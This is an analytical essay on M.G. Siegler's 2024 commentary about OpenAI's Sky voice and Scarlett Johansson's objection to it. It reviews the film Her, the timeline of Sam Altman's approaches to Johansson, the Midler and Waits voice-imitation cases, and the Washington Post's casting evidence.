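# M.G. Siegler on OpenAI's "Sky" voice and Scarlett Johansson

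## The Sky voice and the dispute over it

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of its chatbot ChatGPT that could hold a fast, expressive spoken conversation. Many listeners thought its voice, which OpenAI called Sky, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, particularly as the artificial companion she voiced in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI paused Sky six days later. The next day Johansson disclosed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September, that she had declined, and that he had tried again just before the demonstration. OpenAI answered that Sky was the natural voice of a different actress, whom it had hired before Altman approached Johansson. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, commented on the dispute almost daily on his website Spyglass. He was at first delighted by the demonstration.

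### M.G. Siegler and Spyglass

Siegler worked as a web developer and then reported on startups for the technology sites VentureBeat and TechCrunch, according to *M.G. Siegler*, a profile by GV, the venture capital firm that later employed him. In October 2011, *Q&A with MG Siegler* (Primack, 2011) reported that the 29-year-old blogger was leaving journalism to join his former TechCrunch boss, Mike Arrington, at a new investment fund, CrunchFund. Nineteen months later Siegler moved to Google Ventures, since renamed GV, as a general partner. Gruber (2013) quoted the announcement with some surprise on the blog Daring Fireball. Siegler launched Spyglass in 2024 as a combined blog, column and newsletter, mostly about technology with some entertainment. By then he had moved from the San Francisco area to London, and in *In From the Cold* he introduced himself to subscribers as "a writer who invests,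 rather than an investor who writes." He had long been interested in talking computers. In Spyglass' *OpenAI Changes the Vocal Computing Game!* he recalled making his father buy early dictation software, and in 2011 he broke the news that Apple would build the Siri assistant into the iPhone.

Siegler's work at GV bears on what he wrote about OpenAI, because all of GV's money comes from Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google competes directly with OpenAI. GV describes itself as a "non-strategic" firm that invests independently of Alphabet, and Siegler (2025), in *Collect Them All (AI Edition)*, joked about how often he had to explain this while he worked there. He appears to have left GV formally only in June 2024, so he may still have been attached to the firm when he wrote about Sky. In *Nearly Afar*, he acknowledged "a myriad of financial conflicts" from his investing and admitted that he had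 flagged them only sporadically. GV's partial list of the companies he backed includes Slack, Stripe and the podcasting company Anchor, but not OpenAI. Any bias from the Google connection would probably be against OpenAI.

### *Her* and ChatGPT's voice

*Her*, which Spike Jonze wrote and directed, is set in a near-future Los Angeles. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man going through a divorce, writes personal letters for other people for a living. He buys an artificially intelligent operating system and chooses a feminine voice for it, and the system names itself Samantha. The two talk about his marriage and her growing abilities, and they fall in love. Theodore later learns that Samantha is talking with thousands of other people at the same time and has fallen in love with hundreds of them. In the end, she and all the other operating systems leave for a place she cannot explain to him.

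Samantha has no body, so Johansson's performance consists entirely of her voice. Jonze first recorded Samantha Morton in the part, then replaced her with Johansson during editing because he felt the character needed something different. Many viewers therefore already associated a warm, slightly husky, amused female computer voice with Johansson. Jones (2024) reported in *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT* that Altman had called the film his favourite science fiction movie at an event in September 2023.

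That same month, OpenAI announced ChatGPT's first voice feature in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). Paying users could talk with the chatbot on their phones and choose among five voices: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. OpenAI had made each voice with a professional actor, using a text-to-speech model that could produce human-like audio from a few seconds of sample speech. The company warned that people could misuse the technology to impersonate public figures, and gave that risk as a reason for limiting it to voice chat, with actors it had worked with directly.

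The 2023 voice feature was slow and rather flat because it used three separate models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech into text, a second (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT) wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Because the second model handled only text, it could not detect the user's tone or background noise, and it could not laugh, sing or express emotion in its answer.

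GPT-4o, the model OpenAI showed on 13 May 2024, did the whole job in a single neural network that took in sound and produced sound. In OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the company gave an average response time of 320 milliseconds, about that of a person in conversation. The model could adapt its tone, and users could interrupt it. In the live demonstration it bantered with OpenAI's employees in a manner that many people heard as flirtatious. But OpenAI released only the text and image functions that day. It promised the new voice mode to some paying subscribers in the following weeks, which means that during the dispute the public could watch the expressive Sky on video and use only the older, flatter one. (The technology has moved on since. Uberti and Malkani, in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe OpenAI's third-generation system, GPT-Live, which can listen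 and speak at the same time. OpenAI began putting it into ChatGPT in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026).)

### Chronology

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's post *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), which the company published on 19 May and expanded three days later. Johansson gave only approximate dates.

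| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | A casting agency working for OpenAI issues a call for voice actors. More than 400 submissions arrive in under a week. |
| June and July 2023 | The five chosen actors, Sky's among them, record in San Francisco. |
| 11 September 2023 | Altman speaks with Johansson and her team about lending her voice to ChatGPT. |
| About 18 September 2023 | Johansson declines through her agent. |
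| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI releases the five voices, including Sky. |
| 10 May 2024 | Altman contacts Johansson's team a second time. |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o. Altman posts the single word "her" on X, formerly Twitter. |
| 15 May 2024 | OpenAI and Johansson's team begin talks about Sky. |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI publishes its account of the casting and announces that it is pausing Sky. |
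| 20 May 2024 | Johansson issues her statement. Altman replies with a denial and an apology. |
| 22 May 2024 | OpenAI adds dates to its account, including that of Altman's first approach to Johansson. |

When OpenAI first explained how it had chosen its voices, it did not mention that its chief executive had twice tried to recruit Johansson, the actress people thought they were hearing. The public learned of both approaches from her. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* (2024) called them "a relevant bit of evidence that the company never shared."

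### Johansson's account

Johansson gave her version in a written statement, which NPR's Bobby Allyn was among the first to report. She said Altman told her in September 2023 that by voicing ChatGPT she could bridge the gap between technology companies and creative workers, and help people feel at ease with the changes AI was bringing. She said he thought her voice would be comforting, and that she declined for personal reasons after long consideration.

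In NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), Johansson said the voice in the demonstration was "so eerily similar to mine" that her closest friends and news outlets could not tell the difference. She took Altman's "her" post as a hint that the similarity was deliberate. She hired lawyers, who wrote two letters asking OpenAI to explain exactly how it had made Sky. She said OpenAI "reluctantly" agreed to withdraw the voice as a result. She also called for transparency and for legislation to protect people's likenesses.

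Johansson complained that Altman had pursued a voice resembling hers after she had refused, and she asked how OpenAI had created it. She did not claim that OpenAI had built Sky from recordings of her.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI responded mainly by describing how it chose the voices. It wrote that in early 2023 it began working with independent casting directors and producers, and agreed with them on criteria that included a voice that "feels timeless," an approachable voice that inspires trust, and a warm, charismatic voice with a rich tone. Applicants recorded scripted ChatGPT replies on subjects such as mindfulness and travel plans. The casting team chose 14 actors, narrowed the list further, and presented its favourites to OpenAI, where an internal team picked the final five. OpenAI said it pays each actor above the top market rate and will keep paying them as long as it uses their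 voices. It withheld the name of Sky's actress to protect her privacy.

Asked about the likeness in the week of the demonstration, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told NPR that the company had not patterned any voice on the film and that she "had to go and listen to Scarlett Johansson's voice." In a statement on 20 May, Altman said that Sky's voice was not Johansson's, that OpenAI had never intended it to resemble hers, and that the company had cast the actress who voiced Sky before any outreach to Johansson. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* cites casting documents and interviews that support this order of events. Altman said OpenAI had paused Sky "out of respect" for Johansson, and he apologized: "We are sorry to Ms. Johansson that we didn't communicate better."

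Altman's denial and apology were both narrowly worded. He denied intending the voice to resemble Johansson's, which does not rule out a resemblance, and he apologised for poor communication rather than for the voice or the "her" post.

### Where the accounts differ

Nobody disputes that Altman approached Johansson twice or that she turned him down the first time. Johansson and OpenAI disagree about what he was offering. Johansson wrote that Altman wanted to hire her "to voice the current ChatGPT 4.0 system," which sounds like an offer to be *the* voice of the product. OpenAI wrote that he discussed her becoming a sixth voice alongside the existing five, which included Sky. From Johansson's account, a reader would naturally take Sky for a substitute brought in after she declined, whereas in OpenAI's account Sky was already recorded and would have been released whatever she decided.

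Both sides may be honest. Altman may have pitched the role to a famous actress in grander terms than his product team would have used, and Johansson's phrase "ChatGPT 4.0" may not be exact, since no OpenAI product has that name. Neither side has published a record of the conversation. The casting and recording process had begun in May, which makes it less suspicious that Sky came out only a week after Johansson's refusal.

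Johansson and OpenAI also disagree, to a lesser extent, about the second approach. Johansson put it two days before the demonstration, while OpenAI's date of 10 May makes it three. The demonstration was on a Monday, so either way she had little more than a weekend to reply. The more important disagreement is about the purpose of the call. OpenAI wrote that Altman was informing Johansson's team of the coming launch and asking whether she might join as a "future additional voice." Johansson wrote that he asked her to reconsider, and that the system "was out there" before the two of them could connect. She plainly felt that OpenAI had gone ahead without waiting for her answer, whereas by OpenAI's account the launch had never depended on it.

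Johansson attributed the pause to her lawyers' letters, while OpenAI attributed it to respect for her concerns, though both may be describing the same talks. Some users objected to the pause. Jones quoted Ben Parry, an AI researcher with no connection to OpenAI, who warned on the company's forum that people might start demanding the removal of other voices "based on subjective similarities."

### A voice that had been public for months

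Johansson wrote that friends and strangers had noticed how much "the newest system named 'Sky'" sounded like her. Sky was actually a voice option that ChatGPT subscribers had been able to choose since 25 September 2023, seven and a half months before the demonstration. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* reported that some users noticed the likeness as soon as the voices came out. But it drew wide attention, including a joke on *Saturday Night Live*, only in the week after 13 May 2024.

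By then, GPT-4o had given Sky the quick replies, shifts of tone and playful manner that the older feature could not produce, and these are much of what people remember about Samantha. Altman had also posted the title of the film. The two effects are hard to separate because the post went up shortly after the demonstration, and many listeners will have encountered the voice and the comparison together. Sky's voice actress had made her recordings the previous summer, but the performance that alarmed Johansson also owed something to the new model and to how Altman chose to present it.

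## From praise for the demo to criticism of Altman, 13 to 21 May 2024

### Why voice seemed ready

In *The GPT-4o Asteroid*, published on the day of the demonstration, Siegler (2024) ranked GPT-4o as a watershed alongside OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and the original ChatGPT. He called this a gut reaction and was wary of overhyping. He then described Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa as dinosaurs staring up at an asteroid.

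Siegler thought chatbots were a good way to introduce people to AI because everyone already knew how to use one, but that typing always limited them. He argued that characters in science fiction had been talking to computers for decades because speech is the most natural way to interact with anything. Companies had tried to build voice interfaces and failed, in his view because most of them worked on either the product or the underlying technology and neglected the other. Siri and Alexa were not "nearly smart enough", which he considered in many ways worse than not working at all. He thought voice needed a new product to bring it into wide use, as the iPhone had done for touch.

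Siegler added two more posts over the next two days. In the one about voice, on Spyglass, he wrote that older assistants had lacked inflection, sarcasm, humour, the ability to cope with interruption and, above all, the speed to do all this at the pace of thought. People learn these things as children and take them for granted. A flat delivery may even suit a weather forecast, but he thought most people found it too robotic for anything longer. Once the novelty of Alexa wore off, its owners were left with music, timers and the weather. He called GPT-4o as big a breakthrough in presentation as in technology, because nearly all of its potential users "are not technologists" and do not care how the system works. He expected speech to be one part of a "concert of computing", along with typing, touch and, with GPT-4o, vision, rather than to replace the keyboard.

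Siegler was judging a product he had only watched other people use. He allowed for this in his first post ("This looks like it works"), and in the second he admitted that parts of the demonstration were over the top, which he attributed to settings OpenAI could adjust. Other early viewers were more bothered by the assistant's manner. A columnist for Fortune (2024) found the persona "perhaps cloyingly over-familiar—creepy, even" while agreeing that it was a very good imitation of a person. In Interconnects' *OpenAI chases Her*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the demos "truly incredible" and the short delay a difficult achievement, but he expected the spoken version to be less intelligent than the written one at first, because OpenAI had far more training data for good written answers. If Lambert was right, OpenAI had fixed the robotic delivery sooner than the lack of intelligence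 that Siegler blamed for the failure of Siri and Alexa. Lambert also noticed that a user had to make a clear sound to interrupt GPT-4o, whereas a person who is speaking will often stop when the listener's expression changes.

One footnote in Siegler's first post matters more for the later dispute than anything in the main text. In it he agreed that *Her* deserved the attention it was getting, and added that OpenAI's choice of voice for the demonstrations was clearly "intentional". He also spoke up for TARS, the wisecracking robot in *Interstellar*. His comment on the voice was a compliment. He did not say whether he thought OpenAI had wanted a companionable voice in the style of Samantha or a voice like Johansson's in particular, and on 13 May few people had any reason to separate the two. He last edited the page on 2 September 2024, so the footnote may have been added or reworded after the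 first day. Either way, he was giving an admirer's impression of the voice and claimed no inside knowledge of how OpenAI had cast it.

### The ending of *Her*

Some people also mocked Altman's "her" post because they thought he had missed the point of the film. Brian Barrett's article in *Wired* was titled "I Am Once Again Asking Our Tech Overlords to Watch the Whole Movie". In *GPT-4o & the End of 'Her'*, Siegler called this general argument "dumb", but he excused Barrett, who had tried to make some nuanced points, and mainly criticized the cruder jokes on X.

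Siegler's argument has three parts. First, films are fiction and not "historical documentaries", so nobody can predict from the plot of *Her* what a real product will do to its users. Second, a film may still inspire real products. He anticipated the reply that if the ending is irrelevant then so is the rest, and answered it with an example. In *Minority Report*, Tom Cruise's character watches immersive recordings of his abducted son. Apple's Vision Pro headset plays home videos similarly, and Siegler found them moving. Nobody thinks Apple should have abandoned the feature because the film is bleak. Third, he said the ending of *Her* has less to do with AI than with director Spike Jonze's divorce. He read it as Jonze's apology to his former wife, the film-maker Sofia Coppola, who had taken some digs at him in *Lost in Translation* ten years earlier.

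So Siegler did take the inspiration and rule out the warning, and there is a case for treating them differently. A critic who borrows a warning from a film is claiming that real people will behave as the characters do, and a screenplay is poor evidence for that, whereas an engineer who borrows an interface only has to want it and find a way to build it. But the distinction works better for *Minority Report* than for *Her*. Samantha is attractive because she is warm, attentive and always available, which is also why Theodore becomes so attached to her. Anyone who expects customers to enjoy a voice like hers is already predicting how people will respond to it.

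Altman had also treated the film as a forecast. When he named it as his favourite in September 2023, he talked about "the number of things that I think Her got right", such as the way people would interact with an AI, according to Film Stories' *What OpenAI CEO Sam Altman gets wrong about his favourite film*. Since he had credited Jonze with foresight about the interface, his critics could fairly ask about the film's last half hour too.

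Siegler was also unfair to the passage he quoted. Barrett pointed out that Theodore faces his "messy, human relationships" only after Samantha leaves, when he writes to his ex-wife and watches a sunrise with his neighbour. Barrett called these simple human acts that "an enabling AI" had deferred. The passage described one character, but Siegler restated it as an easily ridiculed prediction that everyone who used GPT-4o would neglect the people around them and notice only when the bots went away. Siegler himself accepted that a film can teach something "on some thought-provoking level", and Barrett's point depended on little more than that.

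Siegler again chose among a film's lessons at the end of his post about voice. He recalled the famous line from *Jurassic Park* about scientists who never stopped to think whether they should, but decided it was perhaps the opposite of what he was looking for. He instead quoted "You did it. You crazy son of a bitch, you did it" from the same film, in which the dinosaurs escape their fences.

### Jonze's own account of the film

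Jonze's comments on *Her* give Siegler some support, but not enough. He told the New York Times in 2013 that technology can bring people closer or push them apart, "and that's not what this movie is about", according to The Ringer's *How Prophetic Was ‘Her’?* (2023). He was blunter in an irritable BBC interview, described in Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know ‘Her’ Is NOT About Technology*, where he said the film was not a commentary on technology and society, which were only "the setting". Grantland's writer found this insistence a little naïve. Jonze was less categorical in an NPR interview that GBH published in 2013. He said the film touched on "the way we live in our modern life right now" and a much older difficulty with intimacy. He also said he liked hearing people disagree about whether it was romantic, sad, creepy or hopeful, which leaves room for Barrett's reaction.

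Siegler stated as fact that *Her* is Jonze's apology to Coppola. This is an interpretation, but a reasonable one. Jonze and Coppola divorced in 2003, Theodore's letter to his ex-wife (played by Rooney Mara) is an apology, and Johansson starred in both *Her* and Coppola's *Lost in Translation*. Coppola has never watched *Her*, but she evidently saw herself in it. Far Out's *Sofia Coppola explains why she refused to watch Spike Jonze movie ‘Her’* quotes her as doubting that she wanted "to see Rooney Mara as me".

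Other writers have drawn different conclusions from the same parallels. The Ringer treats the link with the divorce as speculation. Mark Harris, in a profile of Jonze that HuffPost quotes, wrote that casting Johansson put the two films in an "inadvertent dialogue", and an apology is unlikely to be inadvertent. Johansson also replaced Samantha Morton only after filming, so her casting can't have been part of any original plan to answer Coppola. Siegler mentioned the replacement in a footnote, adding "or so Jonze claims". Grantland's *‘Her’ and Rooney Mara, Spike Jonze’s Anti-Twombly* offers a less generous interpretation, in which Jonze used Theodore to defend himself against Coppola's portrait of him.

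Even if Siegler was right about Jonze's motive, that would not settle what the ending means. Theodore writes his apology after the AI has gone, and a viewer can find that significant without knowing about the director's marriage. The critic in MUBI Notebook's *Person to Person* thought the last scenes affirmed the uniqueness of human connection "without undercutting the relationship between Samantha and Theodore". On that reading, the film shows concern for what artificial companions might displace without attacking the companions themselves.

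### Lambert's criticism

Lambert's objection to OpenAI is harder for Siegler to dismiss, because little of it depends on the film's plot. Lambert did call *Her* "an artful warning", but his argument in Interconnects rested on what people want and what OpenAI was doing. He wrote that people crave intelligence, attention and positive feedback, which engineers had found hard to create artificially, especially together. OpenAI had now combined them and was promising the result to everyone for free. It could have given GPT-4o almost any vocal character but chose one "extremely close" to Samantha, and Altman then encouraged the comparison with his "her" post. Lambert also pointed out that OpenAI was exploring whether to allow sexual content in age-appropriate settings, and he worried that the product would end up as "AI girlfriends". Siegler's reply that films are not documentaries addresses none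 of this. To answer Lambert, he would have had to argue either that people would not become attached to such a voice or that the attachment would not harm them.

Researchers have since tested part of that question. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by a team from MIT and OpenAI, who asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People typed for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, but talked for 5.56 minutes with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. For a given amount of use, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness than text (regression coefficients of −0.04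 for neutral and −0.03 for engaging, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4) and with less emotional dependence on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11, scored from 1 to 5). Longer daily use was associated with more loneliness (0.03), more dependence (0.10) and less socialising with real people (−0.05). At high levels of use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than people with text. Participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and a few minutes a day is far less time than Theodore spends with Samantha. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Siegler was right to doubt that everyone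 would neglect their friends, and the expressive voice did not prove more harmful than text, but the question remains open for the heaviest users.

### Regret at the loss of Sky

In *'Sky' Gets Called to the Sky*, written before he had seen Johansson's statement, Siegler (2024) reacted to the pause on 20 May mainly with regret. He wrote that "Sky" was "a nice voice!" and that it "seemed right up at the top" of the many synthetic voices he had listened to over the years.

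Siegler already thought that OpenAI had handled the matter badly. He wrote that it was "not a great look" to use a voice that "so clearly" evoked a famous performance when people feared that AI would take their jobs. He linked the words "so clearly" to his own post on X, which he also links to in *The GPT-4o Asteroid*. This suggests that he had heard the resemblance from the start and had not minded it. But he supposed that OpenAI was responding to press coverage and to jokes on *Saturday Night Live*, where Johansson's husband, Colin Jost, is a presenter, and he saw no indication that Johansson was going to sue. He enjoyed the irony that OpenAI had called Sky away just as Samantha is called away in the film, but admitted that the company was making it harder to argue that the film's ending was not "some great dunk on AI".

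### The update of 21 May

Johansson's statement made the post out of date within a day. Siegler kept his original text but inserted a note that she was in fact very aware of the voice and very unhappy about it. He also added an update in which he went through her statement and commented on it.

Siegler addressed the refused offer first, writing that if the earlier situation had looked bad, "now this is a *really* bad look". He did not explain why, but until then a sympathetic observer could suppose that OpenAI had picked a pleasant voice that happened to resemble Johansson's, or had aimed at the general mood of the film. Now it was known that Altman had wanted Johansson herself and that she had said no. Whatever the origin of Sky, her refusal gave OpenAI good reason to avoid a resemblance, and the company had instead made Sky the main voice in its demonstrations.

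In Siegler's view, Altman's "her" post made things "about a million times worse". A week earlier, Siegler had made the same comparison himself and called it "a natural way to frame all of this". The change is defensible, because Altman, unlike Siegler, had asked Johansson for her voice. Once readers knew about the offer, a post that had seemed to be a joke about science fiction could look like a boast about getting the voice anyway. It could still have been a joke, since Altman wrote in the blog post accompanying the launch, which Siegler had quoted approvingly on 13 May, that the new voice mode "feels like AI from the movies", and didn't mention any particular actress.

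Siegler was harshest about the second approach, made to Johansson's agent two days before the demonstration. He wrote that it was not a good look, using "really" four times. The timing raises the suspicion that OpenAI knew how Sky would sound to the public and wanted Johansson's agreement before anyone heard it. It also made the request seem perfunctory, since OpenAI went ahead before she and Altman could speak. OpenAI's explanation that Altman was asking about a future additional voice would remove the suspicion about Sky, but the request would still have come at short notice.

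Most of these criticisms concern how OpenAI's conduct appeared. Siegler called the affair a "PR nightmare" and recalled that Johansson had already made Disney give way in a dispute over streaming, but he left the legal position open. He suggested what OpenAI had actually done only once, writing that it had "clearly" wanted Johansson for the role and that, after she refused, it looked and sounded to him as though the company had "figured out another way" to a similar result. Altman did ask her, so the first claim is well supported. The second is an inference from the resemblance and from Johansson's account, in which Sky came after her refusal. Altman had replied to her the previous day that OpenAI cast Sky's actress before any approach to Johansson, but Siegler's update did not mention this.

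## Whether OpenAI meant to copy Johansson: Siegler's view of the law and the records, 20 to 23 May 2024

On 20 May, before Johansson released her statement, Siegler wrote that she could sue over Sky, but that it felt "very unlikely" she could win. Her statement made him much more critical of OpenAI's conduct but did little to change his opinion of the law. On 21 May he still wasn't sure what standing she had if the company "truly did just hire another voice who sounds similar to her", though he thought OpenAI had exposed itself to at least the threat of a case. Over the next two days Siegler, who said he was not a lawyer, became more worried for OpenAI when he read about past cases, and less worried when the Washington Post reported on the casting.

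### "Natural" and "sampled" voices

In *Who Is She in 'Her'?*, published on 22 May, Siegler asked whether people can sue because someone else sounds like them, and admitted that the question sounded silly when put that way. But he expected Johansson's lawyers to argue that OpenAI had meant to mimic her performance in *Her*, and that both the film and the actress had rights in that performance. He thought OpenAI's key defence was its assurance that Sky's actress was "using her own natural speaking voice". If that was true, he found it hard to believe that Johansson could do much about it.

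Siegler then wondered how much depended on the word "natural". He asked what Elizabeth Holmes's natural voice was. Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, spoke in public in a deep voice that many people believed was fake. A voice actress changes her voice for a living, so she might well record in a voice that is both her own and a performance.

He was also puzzled by OpenAI's statement that the five voices "are sampled from voice actors". He presumed this meant that OpenAI had recorded each actor saying some things and that its software could then generate any other speech in that voice. He asked whether a voice extracted from a sample could still be natural, and whether this was the same as a deepfake or only similar. He pointed out that deepfakes often start from someone who already resembles the target, like the man in the famous fake videos of Tom Cruise. He concluded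 that "it all feels very gray".

The sampling is less troubling than Siegler feared. Sky was a synthetic copy of a real person's voice, which makes it technically similar to a deepfake, but that person had agreed to the copying and OpenAI was paying her for it. The technique would help Johansson's case only if OpenAI had applied it to recordings of her or had adjusted the output to sound more like her. Siegler's doubt about the word "natural" is more serious, because a performer can imitate someone without any software. Siegler updated his post with two earlier cases of such imitation, which he found in a CNN article.

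### *Midler* and *Waits*

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, decided both cases. In each, an advertising agency hired a sound-alike of a singer who did not do commercials.

In 1985 the agency Young & Rubicam was making television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars, using popular songs of the seventies to remind young professionals of college. It tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes in the ten cases where it failed. It had presented one commercial to Ford with Bette Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance". When the agency telephoned Midler's manager, he asked whether the job was a commercial and, told that it was, said they were not interested. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, played her the record and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler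 record". Several people told Midler that the result sounded exactly like her.

Midler had no claim in copyright. The agency had a licence for the song, nobody can copyright a voice, and federal law allows one performer to imitate another's recording. California's statute against the commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness did not help her either. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Company*, Judge John T. Noonan (1988) explained that the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and that "likeness" meant a visual image. But he found that California's judge-made common law protects a person's identity as a form of property. "To impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity," he wrote. He limited the ruling to sellers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, and expressly declined to say that every imitation of a voice in an advertisement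 is unlawful.

In 1988, an appeals court reversed a judgment against Midler and sent her case back for trial, so the CNN passage that Siegler quoted was wrong that she won a lawsuit against Ford that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992) reports that a jury awarded her $400,000 from the agency in October 1989. She had asked for $2.5 million from the agency and $10 million from Ford, but the lower courts ruled out punitive damages. The Supreme Court let the award stand in March 1992.

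Tom Waits won considerably more in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (1992), a Ninth Circuit case about a radio commercial for a new flavour of Doritos. The agency Tracy-Locke based the commercial on Waits' song "Step Right Up", which parodies advertising. Waits had said publicly for years that musicians should not do commercials. The agency auditioned several gravelly-voiced singers and chose Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting his Waits imitation. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he sounded too much like Waits. At the recording session, the agency's executive producer tried to get him to tone down the imitation, but nobody liked the result. On the day of release, the agency consulted its lawyer by telephone for ten minutes. It then offered Frito-Lay both Carter's version and a safer one by another singer, and Frito-Lay chose Carter's on the agency's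 recommendation.

A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for misappropriation of his voice. It added $100,000 under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false endorsement, and the trial judge awarded legal fees. The Ninth Circuit removed the $100,000 because it duplicated the other damages, and upheld the rest. In *Torts*, a Golden Gate University Law Review article, Judy (1993) wrote that the decision reaffirmed that voice misappropriation is a wrong under California law.

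Siegler thought these precedents would be "major issues" for OpenAI, and they do weaken its simplest defence. OpenAI could not win just by showing that Sky's voice belonged to another actress, because the voice in the Ford commercial was Hedwig's. It also needed to argue that neither the actress nor OpenAI had been imitating Johansson.

Siegler also suggested that OpenAI might say it was not trying to "sell" anything. This seems a poor argument for a company that charges for ChatGPT and had promised the new voice to paying subscribers. OpenAI could more plausibly have argued that Midler and Waits were singers, whereas Johansson was complaining about speech. Noonan mentioned only singers in his holding, but his reasoning would extend to speech, since he observed that people recognise a friend from a few words on the telephone.

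### The Washington Post's evidence

The Washington Post's report gave Siegler much better evidence about OpenAI's intent. In *'Sky' Speaks!* on 23 May, he wrote that the Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, "seems to have gotten the goods".

The Washington Post saw the flier for the May 2023 casting call, which was for non-union actors who sounded 25 to 45 years old and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. The flier contained no request for anyone who sounded like Johansson. OpenAI hired Sky's actress in June, about three months before Altman first spoke to Johansson. Through her agent, who spoke to the newspaper anonymously, the actress said that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The Post listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and judged that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

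Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, told the Post that she had "kept a tight tent" around the project. She said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, alone made the decisions on the voices, and that this was meant to protect the artistic choices of the director and the casting office. Altman was on a world tour during much of the casting and was "not intimately involved", according to the Post's summary of her account.

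Much of this evidence came from OpenAI or from people it had paid. The company supplied documents in response to the newspaper's questions, Jang was its employee, and the casting directors had worked on the project. The agent represented an actress whom OpenAI was still paying, and was repeating what the actress had told her, not what she had witnessed. All of them had an interest in the matter, but their accounts agreed, and a false hiring date would have been risky when Johansson's lawyers were already asking questions. The voice test is especially useful because it addresses Siegler's doubt about "natural". If the actress already sounded like Sky when she auditioned, OpenAI did not have to coach her or alter her voice by computer to make her sound that way. She could still have been doing an impression at the audition, but nothing in the report suggests it.

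Siegler had asked whether OpenAI set out to create a voice like Samantha's or happened to hire an actress who sounds somewhat like Johansson. He now wrote that the documents "would seem to indicate the latter", and he considered these facts good for OpenAI if the actress and her agent would repeat them in court. He didn't mention his suggestion two days earlier that OpenAI had "figured out another way" after Johansson declined, although he added a link to the new post beneath the old one. The evidence counts heavily against that suggestion, since OpenAI had hired and recorded Sky's actress before Johansson declined.

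### The order of events

Siegler described intent as a chicken-and-egg question, and noted that in *Midler* the order was clear. Midler refused first, which gave Young & Rubicam a motive to find a substitute. Noonan asked why the defendants had approached Midler at all "if her voice was not of value to them".

OpenAI hired Sky's actress before it approached Johansson. Siegler's metaphor treats as one question whether OpenAI hired a substitute after Johansson refused and whether it meant to imitate her, but the order of events answers only the first. A company can set out to imitate a famous voice without asking its owner. OpenAI might have wanted a voice like Samantha's in May 2023, chosen the applicant who came closest, and approached Johansson later in the hope of getting the original as well. The flier and the agent's account make this less likely, but the dates alone do not rule it out.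 Likewise, Young & Rubicam would still have been imitating Midler deliberately if it had told Hedwig to imitate her before anyone telephoned Midler's manager.

The dates are also better evidence about the 2023 voice than about the one people heard in May 2024. OpenAI wrote that its voice actors had since "contributed additional work for audio research and new voice capabilities in GPT‑4o", but did not say when they did this work or what directions they received. The Post's evidence about casting can't show whether anyone encouraged a more Samantha-like performance after Johansson declined, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone did. The gap matters because GPT-4o's livelier delivery was a large part of the resemblance.

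A film director whom OpenAI had hired also helped Jang develop ChatGPT's personality, and they began this work long before the auditions. Jang wanted ChatGPT to set a clear boundary kindly if a user asked it to be his girlfriend, and the director came up with a reply that included "consider me a cheerleader, not a participant". This is some evidence that they weren't copying *Her*, in which Samantha does become her user's girlfriend. Siegler was pleased by the director's involvement and thought people were forgetting that there was a human performance behind the technology.

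### Altman's approach and the "her" post

The Washington Post's evidence does not explain why Altman wanted Johansson. Siegler thought OpenAI would have to argue that his two approaches were "completely unrelated" to the way Sky sounded. Even an innocent-sounding connection could hurt the company, because if Altman had heard the finished Sky, noticed the likeness and then called Johansson, OpenAI would have known about the resemblance before it released the voice. OpenAI's explanation that Altman wanted her as a sixth voice is plausible, since a film star would have been good publicity whatever the other five sounded like. It explains the timing of the second approach less easily. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer quoted by the Post, asked why a company with no intention of evoking Johansson would contact her two days before the launch, and said "that would have to be explained."

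Mitch Glazier, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told the newspaper that Johansson might have a strong case and compared it to Midler's. His comparison does not account for the difference in the order of events.

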